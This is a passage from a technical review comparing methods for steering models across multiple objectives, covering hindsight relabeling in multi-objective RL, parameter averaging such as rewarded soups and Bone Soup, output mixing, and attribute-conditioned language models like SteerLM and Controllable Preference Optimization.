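λ, the weight given to the achieved preference, is 0.25 everywhere. If the operator requested weights of 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for energy, and the robot achieved (1, 0), the entry's new weights are 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4 for speed and 0.6 for energy. Even if the robot achieves (1, 0) every time, the speed weights in the training data still range from 0.25 to 1, whereas full relabeling would make them all 1.

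Mixing met the researchers' criterion for recovery in 16 of the 19 harmed settings. In the other three, relabeling had done too little damage for them to measure recovery reliably. In the harmed settings, abandoned preference mass fell from 69 to 6 percent. The gain for GPI-PD on the three-objective Ant grew from +1.03 to +2.42, and to +4.46 with λ at 0.5. Mixing harmed one setting that full relabeling had not affected, GPI-PD on the car task, with an effect of −0.66.

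In most of the settings that relabeling harmed, though, mixing only restores roughly the results of an agent trained without relabeling, which a developer could get by skipping the relabeling. The case for mixing therefore depends on the few settings where it beat that baseline, most clearly Ant, and it isn't known how to identify them in advance.

Nobody has tested whether a training method that resists collapse, such as D3PO, which penalizes identical behavior, would also withstand full relabeling. D3PO does not keep a replay buffer, so testing it would require an off-policy version.

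### A study that found gains

Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025) reach a much more favorable conclusion about relabeling in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They added it to CAPQL and trained on six simulated robots for 300,000 steps with five random seeds. Hypervolume rose on five robots and expected utility on four, including Humanoid, where expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613.

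The table compares the studies' CAPQL results on the six robots they have in common. The third column gives effect sizes calculated from the means and standard deviations that Shianifar and colleagues report.

| Robot | Effect in Bonin and colleagues | Effect in Shianifar and colleagues | Expected utility in Shianifar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, two objectives | −3.48 | +1.2 | 2,371 to 2,943 |
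| Walker2D | −2.16 | +1.1 | 1,056 to 1,321 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.63 | −0.1 | 1,617 to 1,603 |
| Swimmer | −0.48 | −0.1 | 22.2 to 22.1 |
| Ant, two objectives | +0.04 | +1.4 | 1,823 to 2,061 |
| Humanoid | +0.12 | +3.8 | 323 to 1,613 |

With five runs per method, an effect size has to exceed about 1.5 to be significant at the 5 percent level. By that standard, expected utility rose significantly only on Humanoid. Hypervolume rose significantly on Humanoid, Walker2D and Ant, but fell significantly on HalfCheetah, from 8.7 to 6.0 million.

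The methods share a name but work differently. Shianifar and colleagues keep every original entry and add two kinds of relabeled copies. One kind gets a preference based on the episode's return. The other gets preferences drawn at random near the requested w, regardless of what the robot achieved. Relabeled entries make up 30 to 70 percent of each training sample, and only some of them carry an achieved preference. Bonin and colleagues found little or no harm on Hopper across most of that range. The studies are therefore compatible. Full substitution can ruin an agent, but moderate relabeling, much of it close to the original request, may help.

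The random copies might explain the gains. CAPQL normally trains on preferences near equal weights, while Shianifar and colleagues tested over the whole range. If their version drew preferences in the usual way, the copies would have spread the training data toward the extremes. But Shianifar and colleagues did not test the two kinds of copies separately, and they give ranges for the main settings without saying which values produced the results. Training time may also matter, since the gains on Humanoid appeared late, in runs twice as long as those of Bonin and colleagues.

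The formula for achieved preferences still has a milder form of the clipping fault. It replaces each return x with log(1 + eˣ), which is close to x for large positive values and close to zero for large negative ones. Returns of 3 and −2 give a preference of (0.96, 0.04), and returns of 300 and −200 give almost exactly (1, 0).

Shianifar and colleagues warn that naive relabeling can harm learning when objectives conflict strongly, and they propose filters for such cases. One filter accepts a new preference only if the episode's weighted return under it is at least about as high as under the original. This could itself narrow the data, because the filter always favors the objective with the larger return. For example, if an episode earned 10 and 2 with equal weights, its weighted return is 6. The filter accepts (0.6, 0.4), which gives 6.8, and rejects (0.4, 0.6), which gives 5.2. Shianifar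 and colleagues also mention the option of blending the new preference with the original, which Bonin and colleagues later tested as a repair.

### Lost options and disobedience

These results do not directly show whether an agent follows w. Abandoned preference mass is calculated from the best return on the saved front for each w, regardless of which preference vector produced that return. The earlier robot with the reversed preference input has the same front as a robot that follows its input, so its abandoned preference mass is zero.

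It is less clear which version of expected utility the figures use. Bonin and colleagues define it by the delivered return, but they also describe it as computed from the same fronts as abandoned mass. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Felten, Alegre and colleagues, defines it by the best point on the front, as does their software library, MORL-Baselines. The library's function, listed in *Performance indicators*, takes a list of returns and a list of preference vectors, with no record of which vector produced which return. A separate function, listed in *Evaluations*, runs a policy at one chosen w. Shianifar and colleagues do not say which version they used.

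An evaluator who keeps each return together with its w can separate two kinds of loss. For a given w, the shortfall from the baseline's best weighted return is the sum of

- lost options, the baseline's best minus the best that this agent produces under any preference vector, and
- disobedience, the best that this agent produces under any preference vector minus what it delivers at this w.

At w = (0.2, 0.8), for example, the stroll is worth 8.4 and the sprint 3.6. A robot that can no longer stroll scores 3.6, and the whole shortfall of 4.8 comes from that lost option. The reversed robot has the same score and shortfall, but entirely because it doesn't follow the weights it is given. Its operator can still get the stroll by entering a high speed weight, whereas no setting will make the sprint-only robot stroll.

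Bonin and colleagues' front-based measures show that full relabeling often removes options and that mixing restores most of them. The measures don't show whether agents trained with mixing deliver the option that matches the preference they are given. Comparing the rank correlations between weights and returns for agents trained with and without relabeling would help to answer that.

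## Averaging the parameters of separately fine-tuned models

With parameter interpolation, as in rewarded soups, developers fine-tune a copy of the model for each reward, then average the copies' parameters in proportions set by the preference vector w. Because training doesn't use w, the model can't learn to ignore it, and relabeled data can't narrow the range of preferences the model trains on. But the averaged models are never trained themselves, so they may perform poorly or fail to match the requested preference, depending on how behavior changes between the copies in parameter space.

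### What averaging assumes

Averaging two fine-tuned copies of a model, with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, gives a mixture with parameters (1 − s)θ₁ + sθ₂, where s is the second copy's share. Rame and colleagues base rewarded soups on two working hypotheses about such mixtures.

One condition is linear mode connectivity, which holds if, on every reward, a mixture scores at least the average of the copies' scores, weighted as in the mixture. If two copies controlling a walking robot score 10 and 6 for speed, their equal mixture must score at least 8. *Self-Soupervision* (Fuller, Green and Shelhamer, 2026) states the same condition for a model's accuracy on one task and stresses that few cases are known. In all of them, the copies start from the same pre-trained parameters and then differ in something like the learning rate, the training data or the reward.

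The other hypothesis is that the mixtures cover the part of the Pareto front that the training procedure can reach. If so, for any w, some mixture maximizes the weighted sum, but its shares need not equal w.

Neither hypothesis is obvious, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps the fine-tuned copies close together, and that averaging parameters over a short distance has nearly the same effect as averaging predictions. Linear mode connectivity does not hold for networks trained from scratch.

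### Tests on language, images and locomotion

To test the second hypothesis, Rame and colleagues compared mixtures with models trained directly on a weighted sum of the rewards. On three tasks, they measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better.

| Task | Rewards | Mixtures compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, factual accuracy | Slightly worse, 0.367 against 0.340 |
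| Reddit summaries | Completeness, factual accuracy | Slightly better, 1.176 against 1.186 |
| Image captions | Two measures of overlap with human captions | Equal, 0.140 each |
| Image generation | Two learned scores for aesthetics | Better front |
| Humanoid walking | Speed, with and without a penalty on actions | Slightly worse than a model trained at equal weights |

Mixtures did about as well as direct training while needing only two training runs, one per reward, instead of one for every preference. When Rame and colleagues averaged the weighted reward over all preferences, direct training needed many more than two runs to match the mixtures. That calculation uses the best of eleven mixtures for each preference, so it shows that good mixtures exist but doesn't show that an operator who enters w will get one. They checked this separately for captions and found that setting the shares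 equal to w came close to the best result.

The language results come from a 7-billion-parameter model writing passages of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and other reward models judged the passages. These results provide little evidence about long answers.

### Mixtures that are worse than both copies

Averaging the parameters of two models can produce a useless model even when the two behave identically. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. An attention head multiplies the tokens' vectors by a matrix Q to get queries and by a matrix K to get keys. The score for a pair of tokens is the product of one token's query and the other's key.

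Reversing the sign of every entry in both Q and K leaves the scores unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. If the original head is averaged with the reversed one, with weight s on the reversed one, the query matrix becomes (1 − s)Q − sQ = (1 − 2s)Q and the key matrix becomes (1 − 2s)K, so every score is multiplied by (1 − 2s)². At s = 0.25, the scores fall to a quarter of their original size. At s = 0.5, they are all zero, and the head draws equally on every token regardless of the text. Linear mode connectivity therefore fails between the two models, even though each works on its own.

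Copies tuned from a shared start need not behave this way. For any two heads, the product QKᵀ that determines the mixed scores equals the average of the two heads' products minus

s(1 − s)(Q₁ − Q₂)(K₁ − K₂)ᵀ.

In the reversed head, the differences are 2Q and 2K, so this term is as large as the scores. If fine-tuning leaves the two copies' matrices only 2 percent apart, the term is about 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.02, or a hundredth of a percent of the scores. Nothing in fine-tuning favors reversing the signs, either. Every entry would have to pass through zero, which would break the head along the way, and the final model would be no better than the original.

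The example therefore shows that averaging two models that behave well does not guarantee a model that behaves well. It does not show that fine-tuned copies usually fail when averaged. But the error grows with the square of the distance between the copies, so a shared starting point offers less protection as they move apart.

### Good mixtures that miss the requested trade-off

Linear mode connectivity guarantees only that a mixture is no worse than both copies. A model trained for the requested w might still beat it on every reward, or the mixture might be a good model for somebody else's preference. An example from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, makes it possible to see both faults and measure them. Their model has just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

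r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The copy tuned on r₁ ends up at (1, 1) and the copy tuned on r₂ at (3, −1). Suppose a user asks for equal weights.

| Model | Position | r₁ | r₂ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on r₁ | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Tuned on r₂ | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Equal mixture | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best mixture (0.29 and 0.71) | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
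| Best possible model | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

The equal mixture beats both copies but falls 0.9 short of the best possible model. Most of the shortfall, 0.64, comes from mixing the copies in the wrong shares. A change in x lowers both rewards at the same rate, but moving y away from its best value lowers the second reward four times as much as the same move lowers the first, so the best mixture is closer to the second copy. The equal mixture is the best mixture for a user with weights of 0.71 and 0.29, not 0.5 and 0.5. No choice of shares can recover the remaining 0.26, because the straight line between the copies does not pass through the best model. These two amounts correspond to the disobedience and the lost options described in the previous section.

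Rame and colleagues derive the best shares for a simple quadratic case. Each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best parameters, and its curvature ηᵢ, which sets how fast it falls, is the same in every direction. The best model for w is then a mixture in which each copy's share is proportional to wᵢηᵢ, so setting the shares equal to w is correct only if the curvatures are equal. If the curvatures are 1 and 4, for example, giving the two rewards equal priority requires shares of 0.2 and 0.8.

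In the quadratic case, changing a reward's units, for example by multiplying it by ten, doesn't move the parameters that maximize it, so a developer who sets the shares equal to w gets the same mixture as before. The best model for the weighted sum does change, because that reward now has ten times the influence. An operator who reads w as a weight on the rewards would therefore expect the mixture to change too.

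When the curvatures vary by direction, as in the example with x and y, mixtures may not lie on the front at all. Rame and colleagues bound how far the best mixture can fall below the best possible score, using the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. Suppose each copy scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. When the two rewards are weighted equally, the best mixture of the copies scores 0.75. That is within 0.03 of the best possible score if the ratio is at most 2, but could be as much as 0.17 below it if the ratio is 10.

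A developer can correct each fine-tuned copy's share of the average without further training. They could test several mixtures on held-out examples for each preference vector in a grid and store the best shares. Producing a model that is not a weighted average of the copies requires new training or a different way of combining them.

### A theorem about merging

The quadratic case assumes that rewards have a simple shape near the fine-tuned parameters. Shi and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, the second hypothesis need not hold. They assume that each copy is optimal for its own reward under the usual objective for training language models, which is the reward minus β times the divergence between the model and the one it started from. The network can be any continuous function of its parameters, followed by a softmax that turns scores into probabilities.

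Under these conditions, for some choice of responses, rewards, network and preference vector, no mixture of the copies is optimal. The theorem covers the most common penalty, reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and almost all related divergences, though some of these must satisfy a technical condition on their derivatives.

The theorem shows that counterexamples exist, but not that they are common. The proof can use any network and rewards that make merging fail, whereas developers merge networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but whether a particular mixture works has to be tested by experiment. Shi and colleagues add that even where an optimal mixture exists, the right shares depend on w in an intricate way, which is consistent with the example above.

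If the copies differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging the scores they give to each possible next token. Shi and colleagues show that averaging these scores is the right thing to do under the KL penalty, for a reason explained under output mixing below.

### Bone Soup and its mixed ingredients

Xie and colleagues trace the problem to training each copy on a single reward. Because this training ignores the other rewards, averaging the copies' parameters may produce models far from the best trade-offs. Their method, Bone Soup, trains every copy on a combination of all the rewards. With n objectives, copy i is trained with weight β on its own reward and (1 − β)/(n − 1) on each of the others.

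In the example with x and y, β = 0.6 gives one copy at (1.8, −0.45) and another at (2.2, −0.71). Their equal mixture is at (2, −0.58), and its weighted sum is within 0.001 of the best possible value, −2.6. Both copies are near the middle of the front, so a straight line between them can deviate less from it.

Since the copies no longer stand for single objectives, the shares can't be set equal to w. Bone Soup finds the shares whose combination of training weights adds up to w. With two objectives and β = 0.6, these are some of the results:

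| Requested w | Share of first copy | Share of second copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | −2 |

Outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6, one share is negative, so the method extrapolates beyond the copies instead of averaging them. In the example, a request for r₁ alone gives a model at (1, 0.06) with an r₁ of −0.87, where an ordinary copy tuned on r₁ would score 0. Bone Soup can therefore do worse at the extremes, which offsets some of its gain in the middle. A larger β widens the range that needs no extrapolation but makes the copies more like the single-reward ones. Xie and colleagues run a fifth of the full training with β at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and keep the value with the highest hypervolume.

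They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model acting as an assistant and summarizing Reddit posts, and on a smaller model answering questions at length. Each hypervolume below is followed by a controllability score. The scores appear to be the share of correctly ordered pairs among eleven preference settings, since each matches a whole number out of the 55 possible pairs.

| Objectives | Rewarded soups | Output mixing | Bone Soup |
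|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1.06 / 0.84 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 1.24 / 1.00 |
| Helpful, humorous | 1.12 / 1.00 | 1.09 / 1.00 | 1.24 / 1.00 |
| Summaries: faithful, preferred | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 1.00 | 1.12 / 1.00 |
| Answers: factual, relevant | 0.28 / 1.00 | not tested | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Answers: complete, relevant | 0.82 / 1.00 | not tested | 0.86 / 0.98 |
| Answers: factual, complete | 0.17 / 0.98 | not tested | 0.20 / 0.93 |

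Bone Soup has a higher hypervolume than rewarded soups in all six cases. On summaries, its hypervolume is lower than that of a prompt-based method, Rewards-in-Context, which reached 1.23 but had a controllability score of only 0.82. Bone Soup is also slightly less controllable than rewarded soups in two of the question-answering cases. For factual and complete answers, it scores 0.93, which means it put four of the 55 pairs in the wrong order, while rewarded soups put one in the wrong order. Among the three methods in the table, rewarded soups has the largest failure of control, with nine pairs in the wrong order when trading helpfulness against harmlessness. An averaged model can therefore respond to a change in preference in the wrong direction, even when the copies being averaged are closely related.

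Bone Soup's lead may have causes other than better geometry. Xie and colleagues found that training on one reward was less stable than training on several. The model trained on factuality alone drifted from its starting point sooner, which forced training to stop early, and it ended up less factual than the models trained on factuality together with the other rewards. Rewarded soups may therefore do worse partly because the models it averages are worse to begin with. Bone Soup also moves each mixture a little further from the starting model, by an amount chosen on held-out data. This step improved its results on helpfulness and harmlessness, while the other methods kept their published settings.

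The exact combinations of rewards seem to matter less than combining them at all. Xie and colleagues compared twelve variants on the question-answering tasks, including eight with randomly chosen combinations. Rewarded soups came last in all three cases. Bone Soup had the best average rank, 3.67, but one of the random combinations averaged 4.00.

The choice of shares matters. Averaging Bone Soup's copies with shares equal to w gave worse results than rewarded soups for factual and complete answers, and only slightly better results in the other two cases. One would expect this from the table of shares. With two objectives and β = 0.6, ordinary averaging of the copies covers only preferences between 0.4 and 0.6, so a user who asks for one objective alone still gets a compromise.

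All of these results rest on reward models, with GPT-4 as a further judge in one comparison, and on at most three objectives.

### Steering simulated traffic

The most favorable evidence comes from a task outside language. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a system that generates dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving cars. SAGE controls another vehicle, which should threaten the car under test while still driving realistically. A developer may want extreme behavior for a stress test and more plausible behavior for training.

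SAGE fine-tunes two copies of a pre-trained model that predicts vehicles' movements. As in Bone Soup, each copy learns from both rewards, but one is trained with most of the weight on danger and the other with most of it on realism. SAGE then averages the copies' parameters, using a single number to set each copy's share.

Nie and colleagues prove that the best mixture falls short of the best possible model by no more than

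C‖θ₂ − θ₁‖²,

where ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ is the distance between the copies and C depends on the preference, on how the copies were trained and on the shape of the rewards. The proof assumes that each copy is optimal for its own training reward. Near those optima, both rewards must curve downward in every direction, at rates between two fixed positive limits. If C stays the same, halving the distance between the copies cuts the possible loss to a quarter, the same dependence on distance as in the attention example. The bound applies to the best share for each preference and doesn't say how to find that share from w.

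In a simplified quadratic case, the mixtures are exactly optimal for every preference between those used to train the two copies. Quadratic rewards alone don't guarantee this. With the quadratic rewards of Xie and colleagues, Bone Soup misses the best model by a small margin because the ratio of the curvatures differs between x and y.

In experiments with recorded traffic, interpolating between the copies' parameters gave rewards at or above the straight-line average of the copies' own rewards, as linear mode connectivity requires. The collision rate rose smoothly with the weight on danger. At any given level of danger, mixing parameters produced more realistic driving than mixing the copies' output scores or their finished trajectories.

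The response to the weight was very uneven, though. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against a car that replayed its recorded route and against one with a learned driving policy.

| Weight on danger | Replayed route | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 14% |
| 1 | 76% | 28% |

Moving the weight halfway gives 57 percent of the total change against the replayed route but only 14 percent against the learned policy, so a setting calibrated on one opponent may not suit another. Nie and colleagues present these figures as evidence of smooth steering, but their caption describes the weights as used in training, so the middle row may not be a mixture.

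SAGE also generates several candidate trajectories and keeps the one with the highest weighted reward for the current preference. This selection would make even a fixed model respond somewhat to w. To find out how much of the control comes from averaging, one would have to vary the share and the selection rule one at a time.

### Training length, conflicting rewards and low-rank updates

The guarantees weaken as the copies move apart, so longer training could make the mixtures worse. Rame and colleagues tested this in 2023 by doubling the training, to 4 passes through the data for news summaries and 12 for image captions. They found that the mixtures remained good and concluded that a shared pre-trained start is the only condition needed. That is a strong claim, given that they tested only two tasks and only doubled the training.

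Newer evidence from image classification supports the same conclusion. Fuller and colleagues trained four copies of a model for 5 passes through the ImageNet photos, each with a different method of learning from unlabeled images, and then for 10 more passes using the labels. They tested 64 mixtures on eight sets of images. The best was always a combination, and the worst was always a single copy. But unlike the copies in a rewarded soup, which are trained toward different goals until the end, these four were trained toward the same goal in the last and longest stage, which probably made them behave more alike.

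Mixing seems to work less well when rewards conflict. Rame and colleagues found that mixtures gained most over direct training when the rewards were similar. Among the captioning measures, METEOR was an outlier because training on it worsened the other scores, and in that case direct training did better than mixing. Image generation also got worse when they added a reward inversely related to image quality. Conflicting rewards may push the copies further apart and are likely to differ more in curvature, which loosens the bound on the loss.

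A milder failure is that opposing changes cancel out. Rame and colleagues tuned separate copies of a model that locates objects in pictures, one each for small, medium and large objects. Averaging the three copies equally gave a model that performed about as well as the original did before this tuning. Training directly on all three sizes did no better, so averaging did not cause the problem, but a user who asked for a balance did not benefit from the extra training.

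Nie and colleagues report that the angle between the parameter changes of SAGE's two copies was below 90 degrees, so the changes were partly aligned even though danger and realism sound opposed. Both copies trained on both rewards, which may have reduced the conflict.

Low-rank fine-tuning leaves each large matrix fixed and learns a correction UV, the product of two much smaller matrices. Rame and colleagues used it for their language models, tuned a tenth of the parameters for image generation, and tuned whole networks elsewhere. They found connectivity in every case, but the tasks differed, so the results don't isolate the effect of the low-rank form on connectivity.

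As in the attention example, averaging the small matrices separately gives the average of the two corrections minus an error of s(1 − s)(U₁ − U₂)(V₁ − V₂). Here the error may not be negligible, because the correction is small and the error can be just as large. Developers usually start U at zero and V at random values. If both copies start from the same V and change it little, V₁ − V₂ is small and averaging works. If each copy starts from a different random V, the error can cancel much of the correction and leave the mixture close to the untuned model. Multiplying U and V together for each copy before averaging removes the error completely.

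### Combining outputs instead of parameters

The alternative is to keep the copies separate and combine their predictions. Shi and colleagues call their version multi-objective decoding. It relies on a standard result about training with a KL penalty. If π₀ is the starting model, the best model for reward Rᵢ gives response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(Rᵢ(y)/β).

Raise each copy's probability to the power of its preference weight and multiply the results. Because the preference weights sum to 1, the product is proportional to

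π₀(y) exp((w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y))/β),

which is exactly the best model for the weighted reward. No line through parameter space is involved, so the curvature of the rewards does not matter, and w is the correct setting as it stands.

In practice, the method applies this rule to one token at a time. Suppose one copy gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the products are 0.49 and 0.37, so the method chooses the first token. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the products are 0.40 and 0.48, so it chooses the second. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing token by token only approximates the rule for whole responses and may lower quality. The rule also assumes that each copy is optimal for its reward. If the copies are imperfect, the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the logarithms of their probabilities,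 as long as every model stays close to the starting one.

The drawback is that every copy must process every token, so three objectives need about three times the computation of one averaged model. The copies must also all be in memory at once. To ease the memory requirement, Shi and colleagues store each copy as a low-rank correction to a shared model or spread the copies over several machines.

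With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, output mixing achieved an overall reward 12.8 percent higher than parameter averaging. It also had a better front for each pair of these objectives, although retraining for each w did even better on harmlessness and humor. Xie and colleagues found a much smaller difference in hypervolume, with output mixing slightly ahead on helpfulness and harmlessness and slightly behind on helpfulness and humor. Output mixing had a clearer advantage in control, ordering all 55 pairs correctly while rewarded soups got nine wrong.

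Results outside language are mixed. Rame and colleagues found that combining predictions worked better for captions, though it took twice as much computation to run, while Nie and colleagues found that mixing parameters worked better in traffic simulations. In ImageNet tests by Fuller and colleagues, combining the outputs of ordinary fine-tuned copies gave 80.1 percent accuracy on standard photos, against 79.1 percent for averaging their parameters. Averaging was more accurate on two sets of corrupted photos, with 30.9 percent against 30.0 on one and 22.1 percent against 20.1 on the other.

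Output mixing requires only that the models share a token vocabulary, while averaging requires the same architecture and the same starting parameters. Output mixing also tolerates extreme weights better. Shi and colleagues tested whether it could reverse an objective by setting weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness. The averaged model repeated a single word, but output mixing still wrote coherent text, and its harmlessness score fell as intended. Bone Soup's negative shares are less extreme than they look because its copies lie close together, so shares of 3 and −2 reach only about as far as a copy tuned on one reward.

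Combining models' outputs can still produce a mixture that performs worse than every model in it. Shi and colleagues mixed a model tuned for coding with two larger models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality. On their own, the three scored 41.7, 26.2 and 27.4 percent on a coding test. With nearly equal weights, the combination scored 22.0 percent, though it beat all three on a reasoning test. Its coding score rose to 35.4 percent when the coding model's weight was 0.57, and to 45.1 percent when the weight was 0.75.

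## Attributes that cannot be set independently in language models

An attribute-conditioned model such as SteerLM accepts several scores at once, so a user can ask for an answer with helpfulness 4 and verbosity 1. The model learns what the scores mean from examples in which the attributes often rise and fall together. Changing one score can therefore change several attributes of the answer, and a request for an unusual combination may produce an answer with a more common one.

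### How SteerLM learns what a score means

In *HelpSteer*, about 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses, all written by one language model, from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness (overall usefulness), correctness (accuracy and completeness), coherence (consistency and clarity), complexity (sophistication of language) and verbosity (amount of detail). Dong and colleagues' SteerLM method trains an attribute predictor on such ratings, then uses the predictor's scores to label the text for fine-tuning. *HelpSteer* also trains the predictor on Open Assistant, an earlier dataset with ratings for quality, humor, creativity and toxicity, so the predictor gives each response nine scores. It fine-tunes only on text from Open Assistant and omits the original method's final round of training, which added little.

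Fine-tuning maximizes the average of log p(y | x, s), where x is the prompt, s is the list of scores and y is the response. Nothing in this objective varies one score while holding the others fixed. A later version, SteerLM 2.0, changes the training objective. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses the original format as a baseline, fine-tuning a smaller model with a list of attributes and levels in front of each question.

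### Why correlated scores are hard to separate

Suppose every training example has the same score for verbosity and helpfulness, and each response has 100 words per point on that score. A model could attribute the length to verbosity, to helpfulness, or half to each, and all three explanations would fit the data perfectly. If a user then asks for helpfulness 4 and verbosity 1, the model would write 100 words under the first explanation, 400 under the second and 250 under the third. Only the first follows the request, but the training data gives no reason to prefer it.

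Real attributes are not perfectly correlated, so some examples distinguish them. The fewer such examples there are, the less the model's errors on them add to the training loss. The table shows each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer and in its successor, *HelpSteer2*. The last two columns give the data needed to separate each attribute's effect from that of helpfulness, as a multiple of the data needed for an uncorrelated attribute. The formula used, 1/(1 − r²), is exact for a linear model with two inputs but only a rough guide for a language model.

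| Attribute | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Data needed, HelpSteer | Data needed, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 3.7 times | 9.0 times |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |

Helpfulness, correctness and coherence are correlated. In HelpSteer, correctness alone explains 72.7 percent of the variation in helpfulness (0.8525²), and adding the other three attributes raises this only to 73.0 percent. Coherence therefore adds almost nothing once correctness is known, which implies that coherence and correctness are correlated at roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

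*HelpSteer* also reports fine-tuning runs that each left out one attribute's scores. It concludes that the model can use each attribute effectively, because the outside measure of each attribute got worse without its score. For the three attributes in the cluster, however, removing a different score worsened the measure more. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 56.1 to 54.7 percent without the correctness score and to 52.2 percent without the verbosity score. Removing the verbosity score also worsened the measure of coherence far more than removing the coherence score did. Only the complexity and verbosity scores affected their own measures more than any other score did. These are single training runs, so small differences may be noise, but the pattern is what one would expect if scores in the cluster can partly substitute for one another.

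### How rare an unusual request can be

Probably few responses in the *HelpSteer* data have both helpfulness 4 and verbosity 0. *HelpSteer* reports averages, spreads and correlations but not the number of responses with each combination, so any count is an estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve and are rounded to whole numbers, about 23 percent of responses have helpfulness 4 and 13 percent have verbosity 0. If the two were unrelated, 3.1 percent would have both, or about 1,150 responses. The correlation of 0.26 roughly halves this to 1.6 percent, or about 590. If verbosity 1 also counts as low, the share rises to about 8 percent. By the same method, almost no responses should have helpfulness 4 and correctness 1 or below.

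In HelpSteer2, verbosity is almost uncorrelated with helpfulness, yet the share of responses with helpfulness 4 and verbosity 0 is even lower, at an estimated 0.6 percent, or about 130 of 21,362. Stronger models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses, which were three times as long on average, and very terse answers became rare. A low correlation therefore does not guarantee that the data contains examples of every combination.

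These counts give only a rough idea of the problem's scale, because the fine-tuning used Open Assistant responses with predicted scores. The correlations among those scores could be even higher, because a predictor tends to smooth out the random disagreements that lower the correlations among human ratings.

The usual run-time settings do not test whether the model can separate the attributes. *HelpSteer* sets creativity, humor and toxicity to 0 and everything else to 4, which raises helpfulness, correctness and coherence together. The resulting model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, against 6.29 for a model trained without scores. The scores can therefore improve answers, but a model that treated helpfulness, correctness and coherence as a single quality score might do equally well.

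### Three sources of correlation

Some attributes are naturally correlated. An incorrect answer is rarely helpful, for example, so a model's inability to combine a helpfulness score of 4 with a correctness score of 0 is not a fault.

Other dependencies between attributes come from the people who rate the responses. Raters may rate a long answer as more helpful because it looks thorough. The attributes' definitions can also overlap. *HelpSteer*'s guidelines define an answer as correct only if it covers everything the instruction requires, which favors longer answers. They also treat repetition as a flaw in coherence, so padding an answer with repetition raises its verbosity and lowers its coherence by definition.

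*HelpSteer2* attributes the fall in verbosity's correlation with helpfulness, from 0.26 to 0.06, to annotators who were less influenced by length. The new procedure was more careful, with at least three annotators for each response instead of one. But the responses changed too, so extra detail may have become less useful. Separating the two explanations would require both groups of annotators to rate the same responses. Agreement between annotators also remained uneven. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity, so the model is trained on less consistent ratings of those two attributes.

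A model may link attributes that could vary separately. It might have learned a shortcut from its training data, or it might represent two attributes in overlapping ways. A test for this has to use requests that some answer could satisfy, and it has to score each attribute independently of the other. Better annotation helps with faulty ratings, but a model can still link the attributes after training on perfect ratings.

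### Controllable Preference Optimization

An early attempt to control several attributes shows what can happen to the ones a user leaves unset. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to follow preference tokens, which are labels in the prompt that request a level from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. The first stage resembles SteerLM. The second trains the model on pairs of responses to favor the one with the higher total reward. If pᵢ is a response's score on attribute i and cᵢ is the requested level, that attribute contributes

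−λᵢ|pᵢ − cᵢ| if the user has set it, and pᵢ if not,

where λᵢ sets the strength of control. The contributions are then weighted and added. The model should thus match the levels that the user sets and maximize the rest.

Guo and colleagues set one attribute at a time to 5 and ran three tests, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 10. They tested helpfulness on MT-Bench, honesty on questions likely to make models invent facts, and harmlessness on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

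| Attribute set to 5 | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Harmlessness | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

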